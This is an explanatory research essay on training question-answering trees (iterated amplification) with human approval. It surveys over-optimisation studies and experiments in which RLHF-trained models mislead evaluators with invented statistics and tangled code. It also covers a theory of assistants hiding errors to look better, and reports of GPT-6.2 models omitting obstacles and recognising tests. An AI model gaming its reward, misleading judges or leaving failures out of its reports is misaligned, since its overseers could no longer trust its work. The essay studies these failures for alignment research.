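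Approval training might also produce more capable systems. Hubinger pointed out that people may be much better at recognising good ideas than at having them. If so, ratings give the model more to learn from than demonstrations do, and it could discover arguments that no person would have thought of. But this advantage depends on the parent recognising good answers, which it may be unable to do when it can't check them.

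Ought also had a practical reason to switch to factored evaluation, which needed smaller trees. The change corresponded to a move from imitation to reinforcement learning in the distillation step.

Christiano later argued that imitation hurts performance and produces odd artefacts, and that a system trained by imitation could easily fall too far behind its competitors to be useful. He guessed that approval training would reduce the chance of this by about 30%. He thought the two methods had essentially the same safety profile as long as the reward came from a judge's evaluation of an action and not from the action's consequences.

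On another occasion, though, he gave a reason to think imitation is safer. An imitator won't deliberately do things its demonstrator wouldn't do, while a model trained on human ratings may find very creative and harmful ways to earn high ratings. Hubinger, too, was more reluctant than Christiano to give up imitation.

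## How large is the harm, and does it grow with the levels?

Approval training may still be worth using if a parent's preference for bold type does little damage. The damage depends on how hard training or selection pushes towards high ratings, and on whether better-looking answers tend to be better. A short formula combines these factors.

### Picking the best-looking answer

Suppose Hugh collects n answers to a question and keeps the one he rates highest. His rating is

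S = Q + F,

where Q is the answer's quality and F is its surface appeal. Assume that both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero. Q has a standard deviation of 1, F has a standard deviation of s, and r is the correlation between them.

With normal distributions, the average quality of answers with a given score lies on a straight line:

E[Q | S] = S × (1 + rs) / (1 + s² + 2rs).

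Here 1 + rs is the covariance of quality and score, and 1 + s² + 2rs is the variance of the score. The highest of n scores lies on average eₙ standard deviations above the mean, where eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 answers and 2.51 for 100. The expected quality of the answer Hugh keeps is therefore

eₙ × (1 + rs) / √(1 + s² + 2rs).

Everything after eₙ is the correlation between Hugh's rating and quality. The table works through two invented cases.

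| Case | Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal unrelated to quality (s = 1, r = 0) | 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| Appeal unrelated to quality (s = 1, r = 0) | 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Better answers look worse (s = 2, r = −0.6) | 10 | 2.48 | −0.19 |
| Better answers look worse (s = 2, r = −0.6) | 100 | 4.04 | −0.31 |

When appeal is unrelated to quality, half of the apparent gain is false, but Hugh still does better by choosing from 100 answers than from 10. When better answers look worse, choosing from more answers makes the winner look better but lowers its quality, so Hugh would do better to pick at random.

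Quality falls whenever rs, the average change in appeal for each extra point of quality, is below −1. Since r can't be below −1, s must be greater than 1, meaning that appeal varies more than quality does. Honest copies of Hugh probably don't meet the condition, because they sound more confident when they are right. Clause 14 is an exception, since anyone who notices the definition in clause 2 has a reason to hedge.

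However, the condition assumes that Hugh can see an answer's quality in full. If he gives quality only a weight of w, so that S = wQ + F, selection lowers quality when rs is below −w. For a parent who can't check quality at all, w is zero and the winner's expected quality is r × eₙ, so even a weak link between appearance and quality decides whether selection helps or hurts. With r = −0.1, the best-looking of 100 answers is about a quarter of a point worse than average, and with r = +0.1 it is about a quarter of a point better.

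### A few answers with enormous scores

In this model, quality either keeps rising or keeps falling as n grows, so a small trial would show whether a larger search would help. This no longer holds if surface appeal has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 happens to hit a blind spot of Hugh's. It gets such a huge rating that it always wins, but its quality is only average. All the other answers follow the case where appeal is unrelated to quality. The chance that none of the n answers hits the blind spot is 0.999ⁿ, which gives these results:

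| Answers to choose from | Chance that a blind-spot answer wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

A trial with up to 100 answers would look encouraging. With 10,000, Hugh would get nothing from his search except a very high rating.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this. They treated the score as true quality plus an independent error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings average quality back to its starting level. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising.

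El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how well the score tracks the goal among the top-scoring options. With normally distributed errors, the correlation among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. With power-law errors, which have a heavy tail, it can become negative. They suggest that when tails are heavy, keeping fewer than the top 14% of options may be unsafe even if the overall correlation is 0.99. Keeping only the top 1%, as Hugh does when he picks one answer from 100, would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

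If the errors are independent of quality, heavy-tailed errors at worst reduce the selected answer to average quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that the loss can be unlimited if the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. A parent would face a similar problem if the most persuasive answers about leases were mostly wrong.

There is some evidence that the scores from reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings, don't have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. The results for random strings of text were less clear. They also searched for texts with extreme scores and found only modest scores. But they thought real errors were probably not independent of quality, and their tests provide little evidence about the tails of a human parent's ratings.

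### The measured curves

Researchers have found that real quality often rises and then falls. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer. They then trained several models, some much more heavily than others, to score well on it, and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by the posts' authors. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people liked them less and less while the reward model predicted they would like them more, until its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

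The reward model's weaknesses included a bias toward longer summaries. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, because mapping the whole curve with human judgments would have been expensive. They treated the gold model's preferences as the truth and trained smaller proxy models to predict them. They then pushed up the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

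They measured the strength of the push by the KL divergence, which tells how far the new distribution of answers is from the original model's. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for n = 10 and 3.6 for n = 100. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from tests with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

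The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If Hugh got the best answers by choosing among 100, he would have to choose among roughly five million before the winner was no better than a random answer. When n is small, choosing among somewhat too many answers therefore does fairly little harm, but a long training run can move a model much further from its starting point.

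Gao and colleagues interpreted α as reflecting regressional Goodhart failure, in which some of the selection is for noise, as when appeal is unrelated to quality. This kind of failure alone can't make the gold score fall. They attributed most of the fall, and so β, to extremal Goodhart failure, in which answers move outside the range of the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. A larger answering model didn't exploit the proxy more, but they compared only two sizes.

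These curves don't measure the judge's own errors, which are an important part of the problem for an HCH parent. They show how far a learned proxy departs from the gold model, which acts as the judge and is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues noted that a real judge may choose an answer that only appears to be what the judge wants, and that their experiment couldn't capture this. If Hugh replaced the gold model, the gold score would include his preference for bold type, so it could keep rising while the advice to tenants got worse.

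*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the truth. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results too. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

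*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites a result that quality inevitably improves at first and then declines under a broad class of methods like best-of-n selection. This can't hold for every kind of score, because quality never declines when appeal is unrelated to it.

By 2026, researchers could say more about how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. For *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they looked for the highest gold score that best-of-n selection could reach with n up to 8,192. In their theory, the achievable gain grows in proportion to

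√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designers allow. Once K passes log M, pushing harder brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n selection, this means that n can grow roughly in line with the number of comparisons.

The measured peaks fitted this pattern closely. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better. Aouad and colleagues concluded that optimising a reward is much like choosing among normally distributed values using noisy comparisons, which makes the formula for S = Q + F look less artificial.

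If the peak is proportional to √log M, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 11%. In a tree, the extra comparisons would come from the same parents, so the proxy would learn their tastes more accurately, along with everything else they can judge.

Bigger models and better rewards reduce the harm but haven't removed it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models of several sizes that handle both images and text. The best combination, the largest model (32 billion parameters) with a reward that took the right answer into account, still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9%.

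### More levels

A tree with several levels can select more strongly than any one parent. If every parent passes the best of ten answers up the tree unchanged, three levels of parents choose the best of 1,000. This assumes that all the parents judge answers the same way, as copies of Hugh would.

The pressure grows slowly, because eₙ grows roughly as the square root of log n. Quadrupling the number of levels only about doubles eₙ. For the billion candidates in cousin_it's ten-level tree, eₙ is about 6.1. If better answers look worse, the winner would be about three quarters of a point below average, compared with a fifth of a point for a single parent choosing from ten. Heavy tails would be more dangerous, because a billion answers will almost certainly include some that hit a one-in-a-million blind spot.

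Extra levels can also filter out mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that somebody at the bottom of the tree writes a false but fluent answer, which has to get past three parents to reach the top. Each parent accepts it with probability 0.3 before training, and 0.6 after training has made such answers more appealing. If the parents judge independently, the chance that the answer reaches the top rises from 0.3³ = 0.027 to 0.6³ = 0.216, so doubling the risk at each parent makes the overall risk eight times as large.

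Whether the parents' errors are independent matters just as much. If the same model, with the same blind spots, judges at every level, an answer that fools one parent will tend to fool them all, so the chance after training approaches 0.6. The middle row below uses the beta distribution from the earlier jury calculation, with an error correlation of 0.7, about the same as for the MiniMax judges.

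| How the three parents' verdicts are related | Chance of reaching the top before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.027 | 0.216 |
| Correlation of 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Identical | 0.30 | 0.60 |

In this example, giving untrained parents shared blind spots is about as harmful as training against independent parents. Adding more parents doesn't help much when their errors are correlated. With nine parents after training, the chance is 0.01 if their errors are independent, but 0.40 if their errors have a correlation of 0.7.

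Model judges share many errors, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors correlated about as much between models from different companies as between models from the same company. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai ask whether AI safety measures in general fail under the same conditions, since several layers of protection add little if they do.

The parents in a tree may be less alike than jurors, because each has a different question and reads a different text. The copy working on clause 14 might accept a wrong definition, and Hugh might then notice that the resulting notice period contradicts something the tenant told him. But each parent also rewrites what it has read, which may remove the clue that would have exposed the mistake.

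A wide tree also makes it more likely that some mistake reaches the top. With three levels of parents, where each parent asks ten sub-questions, there are 1,000 answers at the bottom. Suppose 10 of them are false but fluent, and the parents judge each one independently. The chance that at least one reaches the top is 24% before training and 91% after. Some of these mistakes won't affect the final answer, but the people at the top can't tell which ones do.

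### More rounds

Mistakes can also build up over rounds of training, because the model trained in one round helps Hugh judge in the next. A wrong definition that he rewards in one round can distort his ratings in later ones.

The problem grows if the appeal of false answers increases faster than the judge's ability to reject them. Suppose Hugh accepts 30% of false but fluent answers at first, and each round of training multiplies the odds of acceptance by 1.5. If better help from the model also halves those odds each round, he accepts only 9% after five rounds. If the help reduces the odds by just a fifth, he accepts 52%. The two effects aren't fully separate, though, because Hugh's ratings shape the model that helps him.

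The harm may stay small because Christiano and colleagues designed the loop to work up from easy questions to hard ones. In the first rounds, Hugh can check the answers himself, so he gives quality a high weight and surface appeal has little influence. If the model learns to explain the definition in clause 2 correctly, Hugh can check the notice period in the next round almost as well. The weight he gives to quality could then stay high as the questions get harder, which would keep the influence of surface appeal small.

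Gao and colleagues' formula also gives a reason to expect repeated judging to help. Suppose that designers split a training run into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels in each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final score rises by

β × d × log k.

Under these assumptions, the highest score training can reach grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But fresh labels reduce only the losses from β, not the regressional losses in α.

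In practice, the gains ran out sooner. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of training with a small language model. In each round, a fixed gold model compared the latest answers, a new proxy learned from those comparisons, and the language model trained against the proxy. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds. When the language model restarted from its original state in every round, training it very far against the proxy gave negative gold scores in the first round but positive ones in the fourth. But most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained with every method.

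The results also depended on what the researchers carried over from one round to the next. Keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the language model from its original state worked best. When each round continued from the last round's model, damage from early rounds was hard to undo. In one version, the model over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

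This is good news for a loop with a reliable judge, but Wolf and colleagues used a fixed judge that got no advice from the model it was judging. In an amplify-and-distill loop, restarting the model wouldn't remove a bad definition that had already influenced Hugh's ratings, and keeping all the old comparisons would preserve his mistakes.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) analysed a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. They measured ability in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

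Each added step makes the gaps smaller but creates another chance to fail. Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable model trying to evade it. If skill on both sides grows at the same rate as general ability, the formula gives a 9% chance of success with one step, 25% with two, 33% with four and 27% with eight. If the overseer has no such advantage, the chance is 1% with one step and 0.3% with four. Adding steps helps only if judging is easier than misleading the judge, and when a parent can't check a sub-answer, misleading the parent may be easier.

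Engels and colleagues warned that real-world steps may depend on one another, which could make errors compound or cancel out. Their chain also assumes a model that is trying to get past its overseer, whereas in approval training a false answer can spread without anyone trying to deceive.

Repeating work can also keep errors from building up. Suppose each answer requires ten correct sub-answers, and three copies work it out separately and take a majority vote. If one sub-answer in 1,000 is wrong and the errors are independent, the error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.03% after one round and 0.003% after two. If one in 100 is wrong, the same procedure raises the error rate from 1% to 2.6%, then 13%, then 86%. The threshold is an initial error rate of about a third of one percent, so a modest difference in how often parents accept false answers at the start can determine whether errors shrink or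 grow.

The vote corrects only errors that the copies don't share. The post *universality and security amplification* distinguishes rare random failures, which a large group can outvote, from situations that make the same person fail every time. For example, a clever argument that persuades one copy of Paul to sabotage the group's work would also persuade ten copies. Similarly, Hugh's copies might all accept a wrong answer about clause 14 because it is tidy, and the next model would then learn from their unanimous vote.

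## What happens when models are trained to please judges who cannot check them?

The over-optimisation experiments couldn't show a judge being fooled. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a model on people's ratings. The researchers trained small language models on rewards that resembled human judgement, then asked people to mark answers the models gave before and after training. The researchers had an answer key, so they could see when the people were wrong.

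### Three minutes for a long passage

One task was reading comprehension, with questions from QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages. Each question had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. An evaluator saw the question, both answers, the model's argument and the whole passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators could look up a quotation but couldn't read the whole passage.

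The other task was programming. Evaluators saw a problem from APPS, a benchmark of difficult algorithm problems, and a program the model had written to solve it. They had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The answer key averaged 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

These evaluators were probably more careful than most people who rate chatbots. The reading group was 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The programming group was ten students who knew Python well. The researchers had dropped candidates who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. Those who remained earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

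For reading, the researchers trained the model separately on two rewards. One imitated the verdicts of people who had judged similar answers and arguments without a time limit. The other came from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they first watched how people checked programs. People wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the key. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

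### More approval, but hardly more accuracy

Training made people approve of the answers more often in all three cases, while the answers became barely more accurate.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
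| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training on verdicts about similar answers, the evaluators would have made fewer mistakes by tossing a coin.

We can also use these figures to estimate roughly how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Each newly approved wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while each newly approved right answer raises approval but lowers the error rate by the same amount. If accuracy doesn't change, the approval gained by wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the two increases. For programming, this is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, which is the whole increase in approval. With the Chatbot Arena reward, wrong answers account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the other reading reward, approved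 wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while approved right answers fell by 4.8. The true figures for wrong answers are slightly lower because accuracy rose a little.

Suppose a parent in a tree had the same weakness as the programming evaluators, half of the sub-answers it received were right, and it accepted 80% of those. Before training, 73% of the sub-answers it accepted would be right, and after training only 63%. But the parent would see only that it was accepting 64% of sub-answers instead of 55%, and might conclude that the child had improved.

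At these rates, the chance that three independent parents all accept a wrong answer would rise from 2.6% to 11%, though Wen and colleagues tested only single judges.

The evaluators worked at least as hard after the model was trained as before. For reading, they used the full three minutes both times. For programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the reading evaluators, depending on the reward, and for nine of the ten programmers, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically weaker (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for each reading result) because that group was so small.

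### Wrong answers that were harder to catch

Wen and colleagues found that the reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsense or irrelevant to the question. Before training, the model also sometimes defended one answer at the start of an argument and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their fallacies were subtler. One evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics" supported an answer, but the model had made up the statistics.

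After training, the wrong programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which divide a program into named parts, and a more tangled structure. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterward some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the tests in the key and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, but the evaluator recognized only the earlier model's program as wrong.

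When a judge can check part of an answer, training can favour untidiness, because mistakes are easier to find in a clearly organised program. This is almost the reverse of Hugh's problem with bold type and bullet points. If Hugh learned to distrust tidy answers about the lease, a model might learn to hide the definition in clause 2 among so much detail that he gave up looking for it. The feature that training strengthens depends on how the judge checks, so designers who monitor only length and formatting could miss it.

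Other training runs have increased more familiar features, such as length. Wen and colleagues cite a model that learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and wrote longer but worse answers. The legal answers in the 2026 experiment also grew longer, which a person could at least notice after reading a few.

Model judges have also rewarded answers that would fool hardly anyone, including the empty one-word openings that Zhao, Liu and colleagues described. Developers can usually catch such failures by reading some of the outputs. Wen and colleagues warn that this may not work when training produces answers that mislead people, because the answers may mislead developers too. The models in their study learned to exploit the training rewards, and what they learned also misled evaluators who had similar weaknesses but whose ratings were never used in training.

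The programming result is less surprising than the reading results because the researchers designed the programming reward to resemble the evaluators' own checks. A program that earned the reward was therefore likely to pass those checks too. This makes the result a good model of a parent who tries a couple of easy cases, but weaker evidence about rewards learned from people's preferences. The Chatbot Arena reward came from ordinary votes on all kinds of questions, and it still increased approval of wrong answers by more than 23 points.

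The misleading programs were also hard to detect from inside the model. The researchers used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes had scored 99.3%, on a measure where 50% is chance, at spotting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the programs from ordinary RLHF, the probe was not much better than chance. Perhaps, as Wei Dai's argument would suggest, these models had no intention to mislead for the probe to detect.

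### What an accurate reward changes

The researchers repeated the training, this time rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Accuracy rose on both tasks, so the models were capable of improving. When people graded answers to 160 of the original questions, their approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers they approved increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards.

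This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the problem, since reinforcement learning alone didn't have the same effect. The programming comparison is the cleaner of the two because the model was rewarded for writing programs that passed tests in both cases, and only the number of tests changed. With the full set of tests, evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated.

The reading comparison is harder to interpret because the accurate reward ignored the model's arguments. The arguments stayed generally unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure. The model may have misled people less partly because it was not rewarded for persuading them. Still, the result shows that a model can become more accurate without becoming more convincing, which is a problem for a parent who has to recognise the better answer.

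Training on a judge's approval can still improve answers if the judge notices enough of what matters, as Hugh does in the toy model once he has read the definition in clause 2. Light training improved the summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study. Lyu and colleagues' recursive agents also improved with training when the parent's marking criteria had first been shown to identify successful attempts.

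All of this comes from experiments at a single level. The main experiment used models with about seven billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. The evaluators only judged whether an answer was right. They couldn't ask follow-up questions or get help from other models, and their judgments didn't train another round of models. An amplified parent might judge better than these evaluators, but its helpers could have learned the same tricks.

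### When hiding a failure pays

Training can go wrong in this way even when the judge is careful. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed a judge who sees only part of what happened and makes a reasonable guess about the rest. They assumed that the judge's preferences follow the expected value of each outcome, given what the judge believes. They call this assumption optimistic because real people are less consistent.

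In their main example, an assistant is supposed to install software for a user, who sees only a log. The assistant can show error messages or hide them. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the user can't tell whether the assistant never tried or failed and hid the error.

In this invented example, a successful installation is worth 10 to the user, and doing nothing is worth 0. A failed installation is worth −4 if the user sees the error and −5 if the error is hidden, because the user then doesn't know to fix it. Half of all attempts succeed. When the log is silent, the user thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant failed and hid the error, so silence seems to be worth −2.5.

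| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any error | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Tries and hides any error | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −2.5 |

Training on this user's preferences teaches the assistant to hide its errors, although the user would be better off seeing them. This stops only when the user is at least 80% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues tested a similar example with a simulated user, and the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where their theory predicted.

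They call this deceptive inflation. A model shows it if, compared with a model that does what is best for the user, it makes the user overestimate its results more and also appears to do better. Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, gave an example in an interview, Filan's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. As a child, he could make the house look clean by sweeping the dirt under the couch. He explained that the definition covers behaviour a system learns by trial and error, whether or not it can reason about what the human believes.

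The theory also predicts a less obvious failure. For any way of behaving,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Suppose training finds the behaviour with the highest apparent value, but its true value isn't the highest. It looks better than the truly best behaviour but is worse, so according to the equation, the user must either overestimate it more or underestimate it less than the truly best behaviour. Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these must happen whenever no behaviour has both the highest apparent value and the highest true value, provided that the situation fully determines what the user sees.

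They call the other failure overjustification, which means giving up too much to prove that the work is good. Their example is a student who spends a whole hour with an adviser describing last week's work. The adviser learns more about the work but is worse off, because no time is left to discuss what to do next. In the same interview, Emmons imagined carrying his broom through the living room, where his parents were watching television, just so they would see him cleaning.

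A parent in a tree could run into either problem. If Hugh assumes that a model would state any doubts it had, the model can do well by leaving out its doubts about clause 2. If he assumes that anything left out is unfavorable, the model may fill its answer with proof that it read every clause, and Hugh has only 48 minutes for each sub-answer. He can't tell from the answer alone how suspicious to be, because a copy who checked the definition and found no problem might write the same answer as one who found a problem and left it out.

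In theory, the gap between apparent and true value disappears if the judge knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly about it. In the installation example, a user who knew that the assistant always hid its errors would treat every silent log as a failure, so hiding errors would score 2.5, less than the 3.0 for showing them. Real parents won't know the model this well, and what they do know can go out of date as training changes it.

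Designers could instead try to correct for what the judge believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, and it led to the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Sometimes, though, even perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs and unlimited comparisons aren't enough to work out what the judge wants. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the user's ratings can't show how much they would mind a hidden error.

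The theory fits a tree imperfectly, because Lang and colleagues assumed that the model influences what the judge sees only by changing the situation. They left out models that tell the judge how things went, which they called an additional problem. In a tree, what the child tells the parent is usually all the parent sees, so besides hiding an error message, a child can mislead the parent by reporting that clause 2 raises no difficulty.

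### Unmentioned obstacles in GPT-6.2

Some recent models leave out problems when they report on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, compared two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models performed about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

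A missing file is much like a hidden installation error. If the user doesn't know the file is missing, a report that doesn't mention this looks like a report of finished work. The omission could matter even more in a tree, where a parent would build its own answer on the child's report and pass that answer up without warning that the file was missing.

Nobody has established why the new models did this more often. Raters or model judges who couldn't see the obstacles may have preferred reports that didn't mention them, as the theory of deceptive inflation predicts. But OpenAI also says the new models do better work with fewer output tokens. A model that has learned to be brief might leave out any mention of the missing file to save space, even if no judge preferred reports without it.

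The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. This fits the first explanation, but it is one user's impression of the model's behavior and doesn't show what caused that behavior.

An earlier post, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reviews the safety findings that OpenAI published with the models. OpenAI found that the models were more likely to omit obstacles they knew about. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz therefore expects test results to become more misleading over time, and thinks that similar scores for a newer model may mean its developers are losing ground.

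OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, made the omissions substantially less common. This suggests that the models can often report an obstacle when asked, which is encouraging for a parent who thinks to ask. It doesn't show why the models omit obstacles, because an instruction could counteract either a habit of brevity or a learned preference for good-looking reports. Researchers could distinguish the two by training copies of one model under the same length limit, judging some on the full record of the work and others on the final report alone. If the omissions arise because judges can't see the obstacles, they should grow mainly in the copies judged on the report alone.

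## What have trained question-answering trees shown?

Researchers can only test whether training also makes misleading reports more common inside a tree by training models that answer one another's questions. Few have done this, and the first experiment used answers so simple that they had hardly any surface features.

### Answers made of symbols

Christiano and colleagues tested Iterated Amplification on five puzzles with exact answers. In one, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where an item ends up after up to 63 steps. A short program played the part of the person, H. To find where an item is after 40 steps, the program asked the model where it is after 20, then asked where the item at that position goes in another 20. If σ stands for one step, the rule is

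σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

For an odd number of steps, the program also looked up one step in the table. These lookups always returned the correct answer, so the bottom of the tree was reliable.

The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed about twice as much computation per question, but the researchers consulted the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct examples. Accuracy fell slightly with each added level, because a parent needs several sub-answers to be correct at once.

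An answer to one of these puzzles is one or two symbols from a small vocabulary. If Hugh's copies could reply to his question about clause 14 only with "1" or "2", he couldn't judge their answers by headings or bold type. The program put each sub-answer into the next step without judging it, and the model then learned to imitate the result, so training used no ratings. Mistakes could still get through, since a wrong item in the 40-step question looks just like a right one and the program didn't check it, but nothing in the training favored them.

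One of the puzzles, finding the shortest route through a network, did involve choosing between answers. The program considered two possible first stops and discarded any that weren't next to the starting point. If both remained, it had the model estimate each stop's distance from the destination and kept the one with the lower estimate. The program could therefore keep a bad stop if the model underestimated its distance, much as Hugh can approve a tidy wrong answer. The model still learned the puzzle, so choosing between two partly checked candidates did little harm here. Christiano and colleagues said their experiments provided no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

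### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI later built a tree whose answers were prose. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes training versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. A fixed algorithm cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, repeating this until one summary remained, usually three levels above the passages. The same model was used at every level, and its input included earlier summaries from the same level so that it could follow the story.

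At first the model trained only on summarising opening passages, at the bottom of the tree, because judging summaries of incoherent summaries would have wasted labellers' time. Once its summaries looked reasonable, the researchers added the first task that combined them, and eventually tasks from the whole tree. Labellers wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. The model received a separate reward for each summary, and none of that reward passed to other parts of the tree.

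Labellers at the bottom level read the passage, which took about two and a half minutes. Those at higher levels read only the summaries from the level below and were told to judge the new summary against those alone. They could check whether the new summary matched the ones it was based on, but not whether those were right. They were still better placed than Hugh, who can't see the text behind a sub-answer about clause 14.

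Wu and colleagues tested the finished models on 40 popular books from 2020. Two labellers read each book, which took over 12 hours, and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Summaries written by people sometimes received these scores too. The researchers concluded that the model matched human quality for about 5% of books. On average, its summaries were much worse than people's.

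The ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than those for the separate tasks at any level. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors from every level ending up in the final summary. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. A labeller with the same passage could easily accept this, and a parent who read only the summary would have no reason to doubt it. Ought's judges made similar mistakes with short quotations.

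A trained tree can produce sub-answers that look better to a local judge than they would to someone who knew the whole book. But this doesn't show that training on ratings caused the problem, because a model that only imitated people could also lose context. A gap between local and whole-book ratings that grew during training would be evidence that it did, but Wu and colleagues didn't report such a comparison.

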